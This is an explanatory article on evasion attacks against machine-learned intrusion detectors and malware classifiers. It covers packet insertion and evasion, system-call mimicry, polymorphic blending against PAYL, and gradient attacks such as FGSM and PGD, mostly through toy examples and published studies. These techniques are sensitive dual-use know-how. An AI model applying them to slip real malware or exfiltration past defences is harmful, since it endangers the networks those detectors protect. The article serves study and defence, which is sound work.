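# Evasion attacks on machine-learned intrusion detectors and malware classifiers

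## How firewalls, intrusion detectors and anti-virus software reach a verdict

An evasion attack on a security detector alters a malicious input, such as network traffic, a program or a document, so that the running detector lets it through and it still does its harm. The attacker does not alter the detector or its training data. Virus writers were disguising their code from scanners long before security products used learned models, but fooling a learned model differs from evading a fixed pattern. Research on fooling learned models began with spam filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Dalvi and colleagues in the mid-2000s, which got spam past a linear filter by slightly changing the wording. That was about a decade before the better-known experiments on image recognition.

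Evasion is easy to confuse with three other attacks on learned models, which the US standards agency, NIST (2025), separates by what the attacker controls. Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model's parameters before the model is deployed. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds it to an input to force a wrong verdict. Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, uses access to a running model to work out its internals.

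### What each product observes and what it can block

A firewall sits between two networks and permits or refuses connections according to rules that an administrator has written. In a conventional firewall, the rules cover addresses, ports and protocols. Such a firewall can block a connection outright, but it has little information for identifying harmful traffic on a permitted port, and it cannot inspect traffic that stays within one network.

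A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors traffic and alerts its operators to suspected attacks. Many installations give it a copy of the traffic, so it cannot stop a packet that has already passed. A system that does the same analysis in the traffic's path, where it can drop packets or end a connection, is called an intrusion prevention system. Encryption hides the contents of much modern traffic from both systems, but they can still see addresses, sizes and timings.

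Anti-virus software examines files on a computer, typically when they arrive or when somebody opens them, and can quarantine a file before it runs. Endpoint detection software runs on the same computer and records what programs do. It can kill a process or disconnect the machine from the network, but only after some of the activity has happened. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied detection rules that read records of new processes, logons, and writes to files and to the registry, where Windows stores settings. Commercial products usually combine several of these layers.

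Blocking raises the price of a mistake. A false alert costs an analyst some minutes, while a false block can stop a payroll run.

### Three ways of deciding

The oldest method is to match signatures, which are patterns that analysts have extracted from known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes in a file or a suspicious string in a web request. Matching is fast, and an analyst can see at once why an alert fired. But the method is largely useless against attacks that nobody has catalogued, and a small change to a catalogued attack may break the match.

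An anomaly detector learns a profile of normal activity for a user, a machine or a network, and raises an alarm when an input departs from that profile by more than a threshold. It needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can catch new ones. It can also flag legitimate activity that did not occur during the training period, such as a monthly backup.

During training, a classifier learns a boundary that separates examples labelled malicious from examples labelled harmless. Malware classifiers train on programs, and many learned network detectors train on records of traffic.

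Many systems sold as anomaly detectors are classifiers, because they learned from labelled attacks and recognise activity that resembles those attacks. A product's training data determine which kind it is. An attack has to come close to normal activity to evade a true anomaly detector, but to evade a classifier it only has to fall on the harmless side of the decision boundary, which may include regions where the training set had no examples.

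NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) offers little help with learned detectors because it predates most of them. NIST later retired a 2012 draft revision, noting that the comments on it no longer reflected current technology or threats.

### From raw object to alert

Suppose a workstation sends data to an outside server as a series of packets. Software groups packets that share the same pair of addresses, the same ports and the same protocol into a flow. A function called the feature mapping then computes a list of numbers, or features, from the flow. Real systems compute dozens of features, but this example uses only kilobytes sent and duration in seconds. Anything the mapping leaves out, such as the order of the packets in this example, cannot affect the verdict.

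Suppose an anomaly detector has learned that flows from a workstation average 40 kilobytes with a standard deviation of 20, and last an average of 5 seconds with a standard deviation of 3. A new flow carries 140 kilobytes over 11 seconds, which is 5 standard deviations above the average in size and 2 above it in duration. A simple score combines the two as a distance, √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4. The detector raises an alert if its threshold is 4, but not if it is 6, in which case no person looks at the flow.

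Anti-virus software handles program files the same way, usually with a classifier. A toy model might use three yes-or-no features: whether the file contains an encrypted or compressed block, whether it calls system functions that write into another program's memory, and whether it carries a valid certificate from a known publisher. Suppose training has set their weights to 1.5, 1.8 and −2.0, with a constant of −1.0. A file with the first two properties and no certificate gets a raw score s of −1.0 + 1.5 + 1.8 = 2.3. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts this to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The product blocks the file if its threshold is 0.9 but lets it run if the threshold is 0.95.

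Models used in practice are much larger and rarely linear, but they have the same parts. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature extractor followed by a model. It sorts the features into surface information such as text strings and requested permissions, semantic information such as function calls and data flow, and raw bytes.

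All three toy features came from static analysis, which examines a program's file without running it. This is quick and safe, but it reveals little about an encrypted block except that the block is there. Dynamic analysis runs the program, normally in an isolated environment, and examines what it does, such as which system functions it calls or whether it starts encrypting data. It covers only the behaviour that occurs during that run. It also takes more time and computing power, which is why static analysis is more common. Of the sixteen representative systems that He and colleagues tabulate, eleven use only static analysis, four use only dynamic analysis and one combines the two. Thirteen of the sixteen run on a server, where computing power is more readily available than on a user's device.

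### Why most alerts are false

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. Even a low rate can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. For example, a network might carry 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so roughly one alert in a hundred would be real.

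Bayes' theorem gives the general form. If p is the share of inputs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of alerts that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, f controls the result. Raising detection from 99% to 100% in the example adds a tenth of a true alert per day. Changing the false-positive rate does far more:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
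|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson doubted that people would keep responding to alarms even if half of them were real, citing studies of operators in power stations and paper mills who lost faith in alarms that unreliable. The published anomaly detectors he examined all had false-positive rates at least ten times too high to meet his requirement. The best signature-based systems came close to meeting it, but he questioned whether their test data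 was realistic.

For the same reason, a lack of alarms is nearly worthless as evidence. In the million-flow example, a detector that never raised an alarm would miss all ten attacks and still classify about 99.999% of flows correctly, so high accuracy alone is a poor reason to trust a detector.

Axelsson had to assume his numbers, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured real ones in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, using 115 million alerts that one security operations centre received between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks, or between about two and thirteen a day. That skew is as severe as Axelsson supposed, although the data come from only one centre. Another 49% of alerts correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business explanation. The rules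 worked as intended in those cases, so much of the noise is not error in the narrow sense, but detection of behaviour the organisation did not mind.

Newer models still have this problem. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports a neural network that cut the false-positive rate on a standard set of labelled flows from about 5.5% to about 2%, while catching nearly 99% of attacks. On a network with 50,000 flows an hour, a 2% rate would produce about 1,000 false alerts an hour. That rate is about two thousand times what Axelsson thought tolerable, though his units were slightly different.

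### Why networks are hard to learn

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why operators had deployed so few learned anomaly detectors despite years of promising papers. Part of their answer is that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to what it has seen, whereas anomaly detection requires recognising things that are different. A profile built only from normal activity has to be nearly complete, because any normal activity missing from it triggers a false alarm.

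Completeness is very hard to reach with network traffic because the mix of applications, the length of connections and the volume of data vary widely over seconds and hours, even when there is no attack. Errors are also more serious than in most areas where machine learning has succeeded. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion may do serious damage, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little.

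Sommer and Paxson also described a semantic gap. An anomaly detector flags unusual flows, but the operator needs to know whether they are harmful, so someone has to check every alert by hand. Finally, they noted that realistic public data is scarce because organisations rarely share their traffic, so a low false-positive rate in a paper may not hold on a live network.

Their paper was about anomaly detection in networks, and not all of its argument applies to the whole field. Malware classifiers have millions of labelled examples of both malicious and benign software, and vendors have deployed them widely. The paper's concerns about the harm caused by errors and the reliability of test data still apply to them.

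### Tolerant thresholds

An operator who gets a thousand false alerts a day can't wait for a better model, but can raise the alert threshold. Doing so lowers both the false-positive rate and the detection rate. In the workstation example, raising the threshold from 4 to 6 stops the alerts for every harmless flow that scored between those values, but also for the 140-kilobyte flow, which scored 5.4.

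All the flows that pass lie within a fixed distance of the normal average, measured in standard deviations. With two features, they fill a disc, and raising the threshold from 4 to 6 makes its area 2.25 times as large. With ten features, the same change makes the volume about 58 times as large (1.5 to the tenth power).

Hand-written rules loosen in a similar way. When a rule fires too often, an analyst adds an exclusion for the harmless program that keeps triggering it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of revisions to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, and found that contributors added exclusions on 1,642 occasions and removed them on 304. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a given attack technique. A program with no special privileges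 could satisfy 64% of the exclusions that refer to a file's location. The count comes from an automatic test that agrees well, though not perfectly, with labelling by hand, and it leaves out private tuning by individual companies.

Broader rules would close some of these gaps, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increase analysts' workload. Although practitioners favour such rules because they expect them to catch more variants of an attack, the added workload is a reason to write narrower ones, which a variant can evade.

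Not all of the inputs that a detector tolerates are useful to an attacker. The 140-kilobyte flow could score lower by carrying less data, but an attacker who wants to steal all 140 kilobytes must then send the rest another way, perhaps in several smaller flows over a longer time.

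## Disguising an attack as normal behaviour

An attacker can disguise an attack by changing it until the detector no longer flags it, for example by splitting a large transfer into several smaller flows. Researchers studied such disguises long before modern machine learning, and two of them still work against learned detectors. One exploits differences between the traffic the monitor reconstructs and the traffic the target machine receives. The other is the mimicry attack, in which the attacker rearranges or pads an attack to fit the detector's profile of normal behaviour.

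### When the monitor and its target disagree

Data crosses a network in numbered packets that may arrive out of order, and the receiving machine reassembles them into a message. A NIDS working from a copy of the traffic has to do the same reassembly and hope for the same result. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, described two ways for the results to differ. In insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the target rejects. In evasion, the target accepts a packet that the monitor rejects. (This is a narrower use of the word than in "evasion attack", which covers both.)

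Suppose a monitor raises an alert whenever it finds the word WIPE, and an attacker sends one letter per packet. In an insertion attack, the attacker sends W, I, X, P, E and arranges for the target to reject the packet carrying the X. The monitor reconstructs WIXPE and raises no alert, while the target receives WIPE. In an evasion attack, the attacker sends W, I, P, E but alters the third packet so that the monitor discards it and the target accepts it. The monitor reconstructs WIE and again misses the word.

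Making the monitor stricter about malformed packets reduces insertion but increases evasion, and making it more lenient does the reverse. Eliminating both requires the monitor to process packets exactly as the target does, but a passive monitor often lacks the information to do so. For example, every packet carries a limit on how many routers it may cross, so a packet can pass the monitor and expire before it reaches the target. The monitor would need a map of the network to predict this. Two packet fragments can also carry different data for the same position in a message. In 1998 Windows NT always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux sometimes kept the later data, so the monitor would need to know which operating system each machine ran. Even then, it could miss that a machine had run out of memory and was dropping packets.

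Some disagreements between the monitor and the receiving host were bugs, such as a monitor that did not verify checksums. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found all four vulnerable to both insertion and evasion. Those results are too old to describe any current product, but a monitor that only receives copies of packets still has to infer how the receiving host handled them.

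The systems tested matched signatures. A learned model is vulnerable in the same way, because its features are computed from the monitor's reconstruction of the traffic. If that reconstruction is wrong, the model classifies traffic that the target never received.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed removing the ambiguity before the monitor has to resolve it. Their traffic normaliser sits in the network path and alters or discards packets that different machines might interpret differently. If the X packet in the example had a bad checksum, the normaliser would discard it, and the monitor and the target would both receive WIPE. The drawback is that the normaliser has to process every packet without delaying the network. In memory tests, their prototype handled 100,000 packets a second, which suggested that a faster version could keep up with a 100-megabit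 link in both directions.

Normalisation helps the monitor to get the right bytes. It does nothing about an attack whose bytes, correctly reassembled, look normal.

### The overlap argument

The theory of mimicry comes from work on detectors that watch programs on a single computer. A program makes a system call to ask the operating system to do something, such as open a file or send data. A detector that Forrest and colleagues introduced in 1996 records every sequence of six consecutive calls that a program makes during training. After training, it counts any six-call sequence missing from the record as a mismatch and raises an alarm if there are enough mismatches.

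Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, gave an exact condition for getting past such a detector. Let A be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists if and only if

A ∩ M ≠ ∅,

that is, if at least one sequence belongs to both sets.

This condition is useful because a computer can check it, even though it is close to a truism. The detector needs only the previous five calls to decide whether the next one is acceptable, so a finite-state machine can represent A. Another can represent M by requiring the attack's calls in order but allowing any number of "no-ops", calls that make no difference to the attack, between them. Standard algorithms intersect the two machines and return a member of the intersection if there is one. In Wagner and Soto's experiments,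 this took less than a second.

A system call with an invalid argument fails and changes nothing, but the detectors of the time recorded it like any other because they did not check whether calls succeeded. Wagner and Soto concluded that an attacker could turn nearly every system call into a no-op this way, except a few such as the one that ends the program.

For a toy case, shorten the runs from six calls to two, and suppose that the training data consist of a single sequence:

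open, read, close, open, write, close, connect, send, close.

An attacker who has taken control of the program wants to read a confidential file and send it to an outside machine. The direct sequence of calls is open, read, connect, send, which raises an alarm because "read, connect" never occurred in training. If the attacker closes the file before connecting, the sequence becomes open, read, close, connect, send, and every adjacent pair occurred in training. The attacker can still send the file's contents after closing it because they are already in memory.

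Suppose the attacker wants to destroy a file with a "delete" call. That call never occurred in training, so padding can't disguise it, and A ∩ M is empty for this version of the attack. But the attacker could instead overwrite the file with nonsense using open, write, close, which the detector accepts.

Wagner and Soto got a similar result with a real detector, pH, which increasingly slows a program as mismatches accumulate. They trained it on an FTP server (a program for transferring files) during two days of large downloads, then picked a published attack on that server more or less at random. pH detected the original attack, which made 15 system calls. They searched for a padded version that would avoid detection and found that every one would cause some mismatches, because three of the calls could not be reached without leaving the profile of normal behaviour.

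The original attack opened an interactive session for the intruder. A revised version instead used eight system calls to add a fully privileged account to the password file. For this version, the search found an acceptable sequence of 135 calls, of which 127 were padding. The sequence produced no mismatches, so no alarm threshold would have caught it.

Wagner and Soto checked the disguised sequence with a stricter detector that used the same kind of record, but they did not run the attack on a live machine. They assumed that the attacker knew the profile, at least roughly, and could take over the program without making an unusual system call. They thought the second assumption was realistic for many software flaws, because an attacker can corrupt a program's memory without making any system call. The experiment covered only one attack, one server and one detector, so it showed that the risk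 exists but not how large it is.

### Matching the bytes of normal traffic

Mimicry moved to network attacks as an improvement on polymorphic attacks, which encrypt or rewrite their code so that every copy looks different. Changing the code defeats signatures, but it does not make the attack look normal, because encrypted code contains many byte values that rarely appear in ordinary web requests, which are mostly printable text.

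An anomaly detector called PAYL made use of this. For packets of a given length, it learns the average frequency f of each byte value and the standard deviation σ of that frequency. If g is the frequency of the same value in a new packet, the packet's score is the sum, over all byte values, of

|g − f| / (σ + α),

where α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score ignores the order of the bytes, so a packet with the right proportions passes whatever it contains.

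Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, disguised attack code as normal traffic in two stages. First the attacker replaces each byte of the code with one that is common in normal traffic, and includes a table for reversing the substitution. Then the attacker adds padding until the proportions of bytes match those of normal traffic. If the most overused byte is δ times as frequent in the substituted code as in normal traffic, the padded code must be at least δ times as long as the substituted code to match perfectly.

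For example, suppose normal traffic is 50% a, 25% b and 25% c, and the substituted code has four a's and four b's. The b's make up 50% of the code instead of 25%, so δ is 2 and the code has to grow from 8 characters to 16. Adding four a's and four c's matches the normal mixture exactly.

In the experiment, PAYL learned from 14 days of a university department's web traffic, and the attacker estimated PAYL's profile from a fifteenth day. The estimate stabilised after 8 to 40 packets. The blended attacks evaded PAYL even at thresholds low enough to catch every copy made by CLET, an existing tool that pads attacks but does not substitute bytes.

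Fogla and colleagues lowered the thresholds further, accepting more false alarms. The attacker could respond by spreading the attack over more packets, which left more room for padding in each. The table shows how many packets the attack needed when each packet had its own substitution table.

| False-positive rate | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
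| 1% | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The 10% false-positive rate at the top of the table is too high for any operator, and even at that rate the attacker needs only a few of the larger packets. A second version of PAYL, which recorded pairs of adjacent bytes, gave higher scores to both the attacks and harmless packets, so its threshold had to rise and the gain was marginal.

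Byte pairs make the attacker's calculation harder. Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, proved that finding the best possible blend is in general NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. But an attacker only needs a score below the threshold, and the same paper describes how to find near-optimal blends with general-purpose solvers or a simple step-by-step search.

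To blend in, the attacker must know how the detector learns and have samples of normal traffic to the target. Fogla and colleagues assumed these samples would come from a machine the attacker already controlled. The bytes that trigger the software flaw must also stay nearly unchanged. Fogla and Lee point out that no blend can succeed if those bytes alone push the score over the threshold.

### Do richer profiles shrink the overlap?

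The natural defence is to record more about normal behaviour. If the detector in the system-call example stores runs of three calls instead of two, it catches the five-call attack, because "read, close, connect" never occurred in training. The shortest version that still evades it has eight calls: open, read, close, open, write, close, connect, send. This is the program's ordinary sequence without its last call. The only remaining trace of the attack is in the calls' arguments, which specify a different file and destination, and this detector ignores arguments.

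Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, measured this stretching on real FTP and web servers. Some of the detectors they tested also checked the call stack, a list of return addresses in memory that shows how the program reached a call by recording which of its functions are waiting for others to finish. For each detector, they searched for the shortest undetected way to add a privileged account, which was also the goal in Wagner and Soto's test.

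On one configuration of the Apache web server, an attacker needed 28 calls to evade a detector that checked the call stack and remembered one previous state. When the detector remembered two or more, no version of the attack could evade it. Inspecting the stack added less than 6% to the running time of a test job. These results are good for the defender, but Gao and colleagues assumed that training had covered all normal behaviour, so they did not measure false alarms.

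Detectors that also check the call stack can be fooled, because an attacker who has taken over a program can write to the memory that holds the stack. Gao and colleagues forged the return addresses in a small demonstration program and got past call-stack detectors, including one written by the inventors of call-stack detection. Forged addresses take up space, up to several kilobytes on one FTP server, and some software flaws do not let an attacker inject that much.

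Defenders also argued that checking the stack should make an intruder lose control after one system call, because execution then returns to an address that the detector has verified. Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005), in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, tested this with a tool that looks for ways to alter a program's data so that the intruder later regains control. They used it to attack three small vulnerable programs without triggering either of two detectors, one that checked where each call came from and one that checked the whole stack.

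To find out how common such opportunities are, they started the analysis from 100 random points in each of three widely used servers. The analysis found a way to regain control from 83 points in Apache, 93 in an FTP server and 88 in a mail server. These are opportunities rather than completed attacks, but they undermine the idea that an intruder gets only one call. An attacker who can regain control after each call is back to the original mimicry problem, in which only the order of the calls matters. Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi (2007) responded in *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks* with a defence that analyses the program's possible paths in advance.

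*What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) reports that a 2003 detector that profiles call arguments catches Wagner and Soto's disguised attack, because calls chosen to do nothing often carry strange arguments. The detector's designers did not claim that it would catch every mimicry attack. In the toy example, the added calls could be ordinary, and detection would depend on whether the profile was precise enough to flag the file name or the destination.

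Inoue and Somayaji nonetheless thought that the field had become too preoccupied with mimicry. A more detailed profile needs more training and raises more false alarms. They found that published false-positive rates roughly followed this pattern, but conceded that the data were hard to compare. Deriving the profile from the program's code avoids those false alarms, because the code contains every legitimate path. But the detector then accepts all of those paths, including rarely used ones that an attacker can abuse. One old attack used only a mail program's existing features to make it overwrite a file of the attacker's choice with an undeliverable message. Unlike a detector derived from the code, one trained on ordinary use could notice that this was unusual.

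Somayaji helped create pH, so he had some stake in the argument. The point about false alarms still holds, because operators who loosen a detector to reduce false alarms enlarge the overlap again.

### How much harm fits inside a profile

The overlap condition applies to every anomaly detector, whatever it observes and however it learned its profile of normal behaviour. The detector's security depends on how much harm an attacker can do with behaviour that fits the profile. A high detection rate on ordinary attacks is weak evidence of that security, because nobody designed those attacks to fit the profile. For example, PAYL caught every CLET copy at thresholds that let the blended attacks through.

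Some attacks can do harm while matching almost any profile of normal behaviour. Wagner and Soto imagined a compromised mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third message from a company's chief executive. The program makes no extra system calls, so a detector that monitors system calls would not detect the attack.

In simple cases the harm can be calculated. With its threshold at 4, the workstation detector from the previous section lets a flow of average duration carry almost 120 kilobytes. One such flow a minute adds up to about 170 megabytes a day, which is enough to steal a customer database but far too little to steal a film archive. Raising the threshold to 6 increases the daily limit to about 230 megabytes. Adding a feature that counts the total sent to each destination would sharply reduce the limit but cause more false alarms.

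Wagner and Soto could compute the overlap exactly because finite-state machines described both sets. A neural network's profile seldom has such a description, so an attacker usually has to search for an input that the detector accepts.

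## Searching for an input the detector will pass

An attacker can use a learned detector's score to decide how to modify an input. If one change lowers the score slightly, more changes of the same kind may push it below the detection threshold. The attacker can therefore treat evasion as an optimisation problem and search for the permitted change that gives the lowest score. This is often easy when the input is a list of features. Turning the resulting features back into a working program or a real stream of packets is harder, and many published attacks omit this step.

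### Lowering a classifier's score

A simple malware classifier might check a program for seven yes-or-no features. Three are typical of malware and have weights of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.8. The other four are typical of harmless software, with weights of −0.7, −0.9, −0.4 and −0.8. The program's score is a constant, −1.0, plus the weights of the features it has, and the classifier flags any program that scores above 0. A malicious program with all three malware features and none of the harmless ones scores −1.0 + 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.5.

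The attack depends on the malicious features, so the attacker can add features but not remove any. Adding the first three harmless features lowers the score to 0.5, which the classifier still flags. Adding the fourth lowers it to −0.3, and the program passes. No set of three would have been enough, because even the three with the most negative weights only lower the score to 0.1.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper first presented in 2013, wrote the general problem as

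minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where x⁰ is the feature list of the original malicious object, x is the altered list, g is the detector's score and d measures how far apart the two lists are. In the toy example, d counts the added features. The attacker fails with a budget d_max of 3 and succeeds with a budget of 4. The rule against removing features is a further constraint, x⁰ ≤ x, which says that no feature may fall below its original value.

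Biggio and colleagues kept minimising the score after the object passed, because a defender can catch an object that barely passes by adjusting the threshold slightly. The toy program would fail again if the threshold moved from 0 to −0.4. Other attacks look for the smallest change that gets through. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into these two families, one with a fixed budget and one that minimises the change. Small changes matter for a photograph that must look the same to a person, but an attacker can often make large changes to a program, which only has to work and avoid suspicion.

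### Lowering an anomaly detector's error

Many anomaly detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. After training only on normal activity, it rebuilds normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. The reconstruction error therefore serves as the anomaly score, and the attacker has to reduce it.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, stated the problem for a detector that watches n sensor readings:

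minimise (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))².

Here xᵢ is a true reading, δᵢ is the attacker's change to it, and x̂ᵢ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the altered reading. The attacker can change only the readings they control, which may be only k of the n, and must compute the changes before the next readings are due. The detector must classify the altered readings as "safe".

Suppose two readings normally agree, the autoencoder reconstructs both as their average, and the detector raises an alarm when the mean squared error exceeds 1. Readings of 1 and 5 are both reconstructed as 3, so the error is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4, above the threshold. An attacker who controls only the first reading can raise it to 3.5. Both reconstructions then become 4.25, and the error falls to about 0.56, below the threshold. Because the reconstruction changes with the input, the attacker cannot simply aim for the original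 reconstruction. The attacker also had to bring the first reading close to the second, which they could not change.

### Following the gradient

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one per feature, each showing how the score would change if that feature rose slightly. For a linear classifier, the slopes are the weights, which are the same for every input. For a neural network, they vary from one input to another, but an attacker who has the model can compute them with the same method that training uses. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attack is made without knowledge of its internals.

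Biggio and colleagues' algorithm takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then recomputes the gradient and takes another. If a step goes beyond the budget, it moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when further steps barely lower the score. Where features are counts or yes-or-no values, it chooses the permitted change that best matches the gradient. In the toy example, it would add the features with weights −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.4, in that order.

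They tested this on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The classifiers counted about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only increase the counts. They set each classifier to a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and a linear one almost always failed to detect a malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The attack kept increasing the count that the classifier weighted most strongly as a sign of a harmless file until it reached a cap of 100, then moved on to the next.

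Neural networks seemed much more robust, partly because the search failed. The slope of a logistic output g is proportional to g(1 − g), which is about 0.001 when g is 0.999. For many malicious files, the search started where the slope was too small to guide it.

A search can also wander into a region where the training set had no examples. The toy program with all three malicious and all four harmless features may resemble nothing in the training data. A linear score behaves predictably there, but a more complex model's score may be almost arbitrary, and the search can get stuck at a point that the detector still flags. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that draws the input towards places where harmless examples are dense:

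F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n harmless examples xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to an example and shrinks with distance, h controls how quickly it shrinks, and λ sets the term's weight. When λ is zero, only the score matters. They called the term the mimicry component, after mimicry attacks on networks.

The effect is visible in handwritten digits. When the attack altered a "3" to pass as a "7" with λ set to zero, the result fooled the classifier but hardly looked like a 7. With λ set to 10, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

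On PDF files, the term made the linear classifier harder to evade within a given budget, because direct descent already worked and the less direct path required more additions. It made the non-linear classifiers easier to evade, above all the neural networks, by giving the search a direction where the score was flat. The neural networks' earlier robustness was poor evidence of security, since a better search evaded the same models more often.

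The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) reports that this attack and its variants evaded detectors of malicious PDF files, Windows programs, Android apps and Flash files. But the attack works on feature lists and assumes the attacker can build a real file to match.

### One large step or many small ones

A cruder method than Biggio's uses only the sign of the slope, not its exact value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from a linear model with weights w. If an attacker adds a change η to the input, the score changes by w · η. When each feature may move by at most ε, the attacker changes the score most by moving every feature by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n features and weights of average magnitude m, the score changes by εmn.

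That product grows with the number of features even though no single change gets any larger. With an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.05, ten features can shift the score by only 0.005, but 10,000 features can shift it by 5. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the change

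η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where J is the cost that training would assign to the model's output on input x with correct label y, θ stands for the model's parameters, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. For malware, raising the cost of the correct label means lowering the malicious score. The method is exact for logistic regression. In one test, such a model confused handwritten 3s and 7s 1.6% of the time, and 99% of the time after each pixel had moved by up to a quarter of its range.

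A slope that holds at the starting point may be wrong further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where L is the training loss, α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point in the permitted set. FGSM is the one-step case. PGD can stop at a poor solution, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from images, where the permitted set is a simple box around the original.

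Applied to the toy classifier without being adapted to software, FGSM produces a feature list that no real program could have. With each feature treated as a number between 0 and 1 and ε set to 0.5, the method lowers the three malicious features to 0.5 and raises the four harmless ones to 0.5. The score falls from 2.5 to −0.65, so the classifier passes the list. But a program cannot contain half a feature, and lowering the malicious features breaks the rule against removal. If only the harmless features may change, the score falls only to 1.1 and the attack fails.

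Limiting the sum of all changes suits programs better than limiting the change to each feature. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives the best step for a linear approximation under each common measure of distance. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the best step is the FGSM step. If it applies to the straight-line distance, the attacker moves in proportion to the gradient. If it applies to the sum of all changes, the attacker changes the features with the largest slopes. When features can only be present or absent, that means adding the few that help most.

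An attack's success also depends on how well its software is written. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on image classifiers, giving each the same maximum number of model evaluations. Very few consistently beat the others. Implementations of the same attack gave different results, and they also found five programming errors, so a detector that withstands an attack may do so only because the implementation is faulty.

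### Attacking a stand-in model

An attacker without access to the detector's internals can train a surrogate model, compute an attack on it, and hope that the same input fools the real detector. The tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another is called transfer. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 files labelled by the target classifier, and evasion was only slightly less likely than with full knowledge. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, reaches a similar conclusion about gradient attacks by partly informed attackers.

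Demontis and colleagues worked out when to expect transfer. If the attacker may move the input a straight-line distance ε, and the target is roughly linear over that distance, then its score falls by about

ε · ‖∇g‖ · cos θ,

where ‖∇g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ here is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. A perfect surrogate has an angle of zero. A long gradient makes the target vulnerable whatever surrogate the attacker uses.

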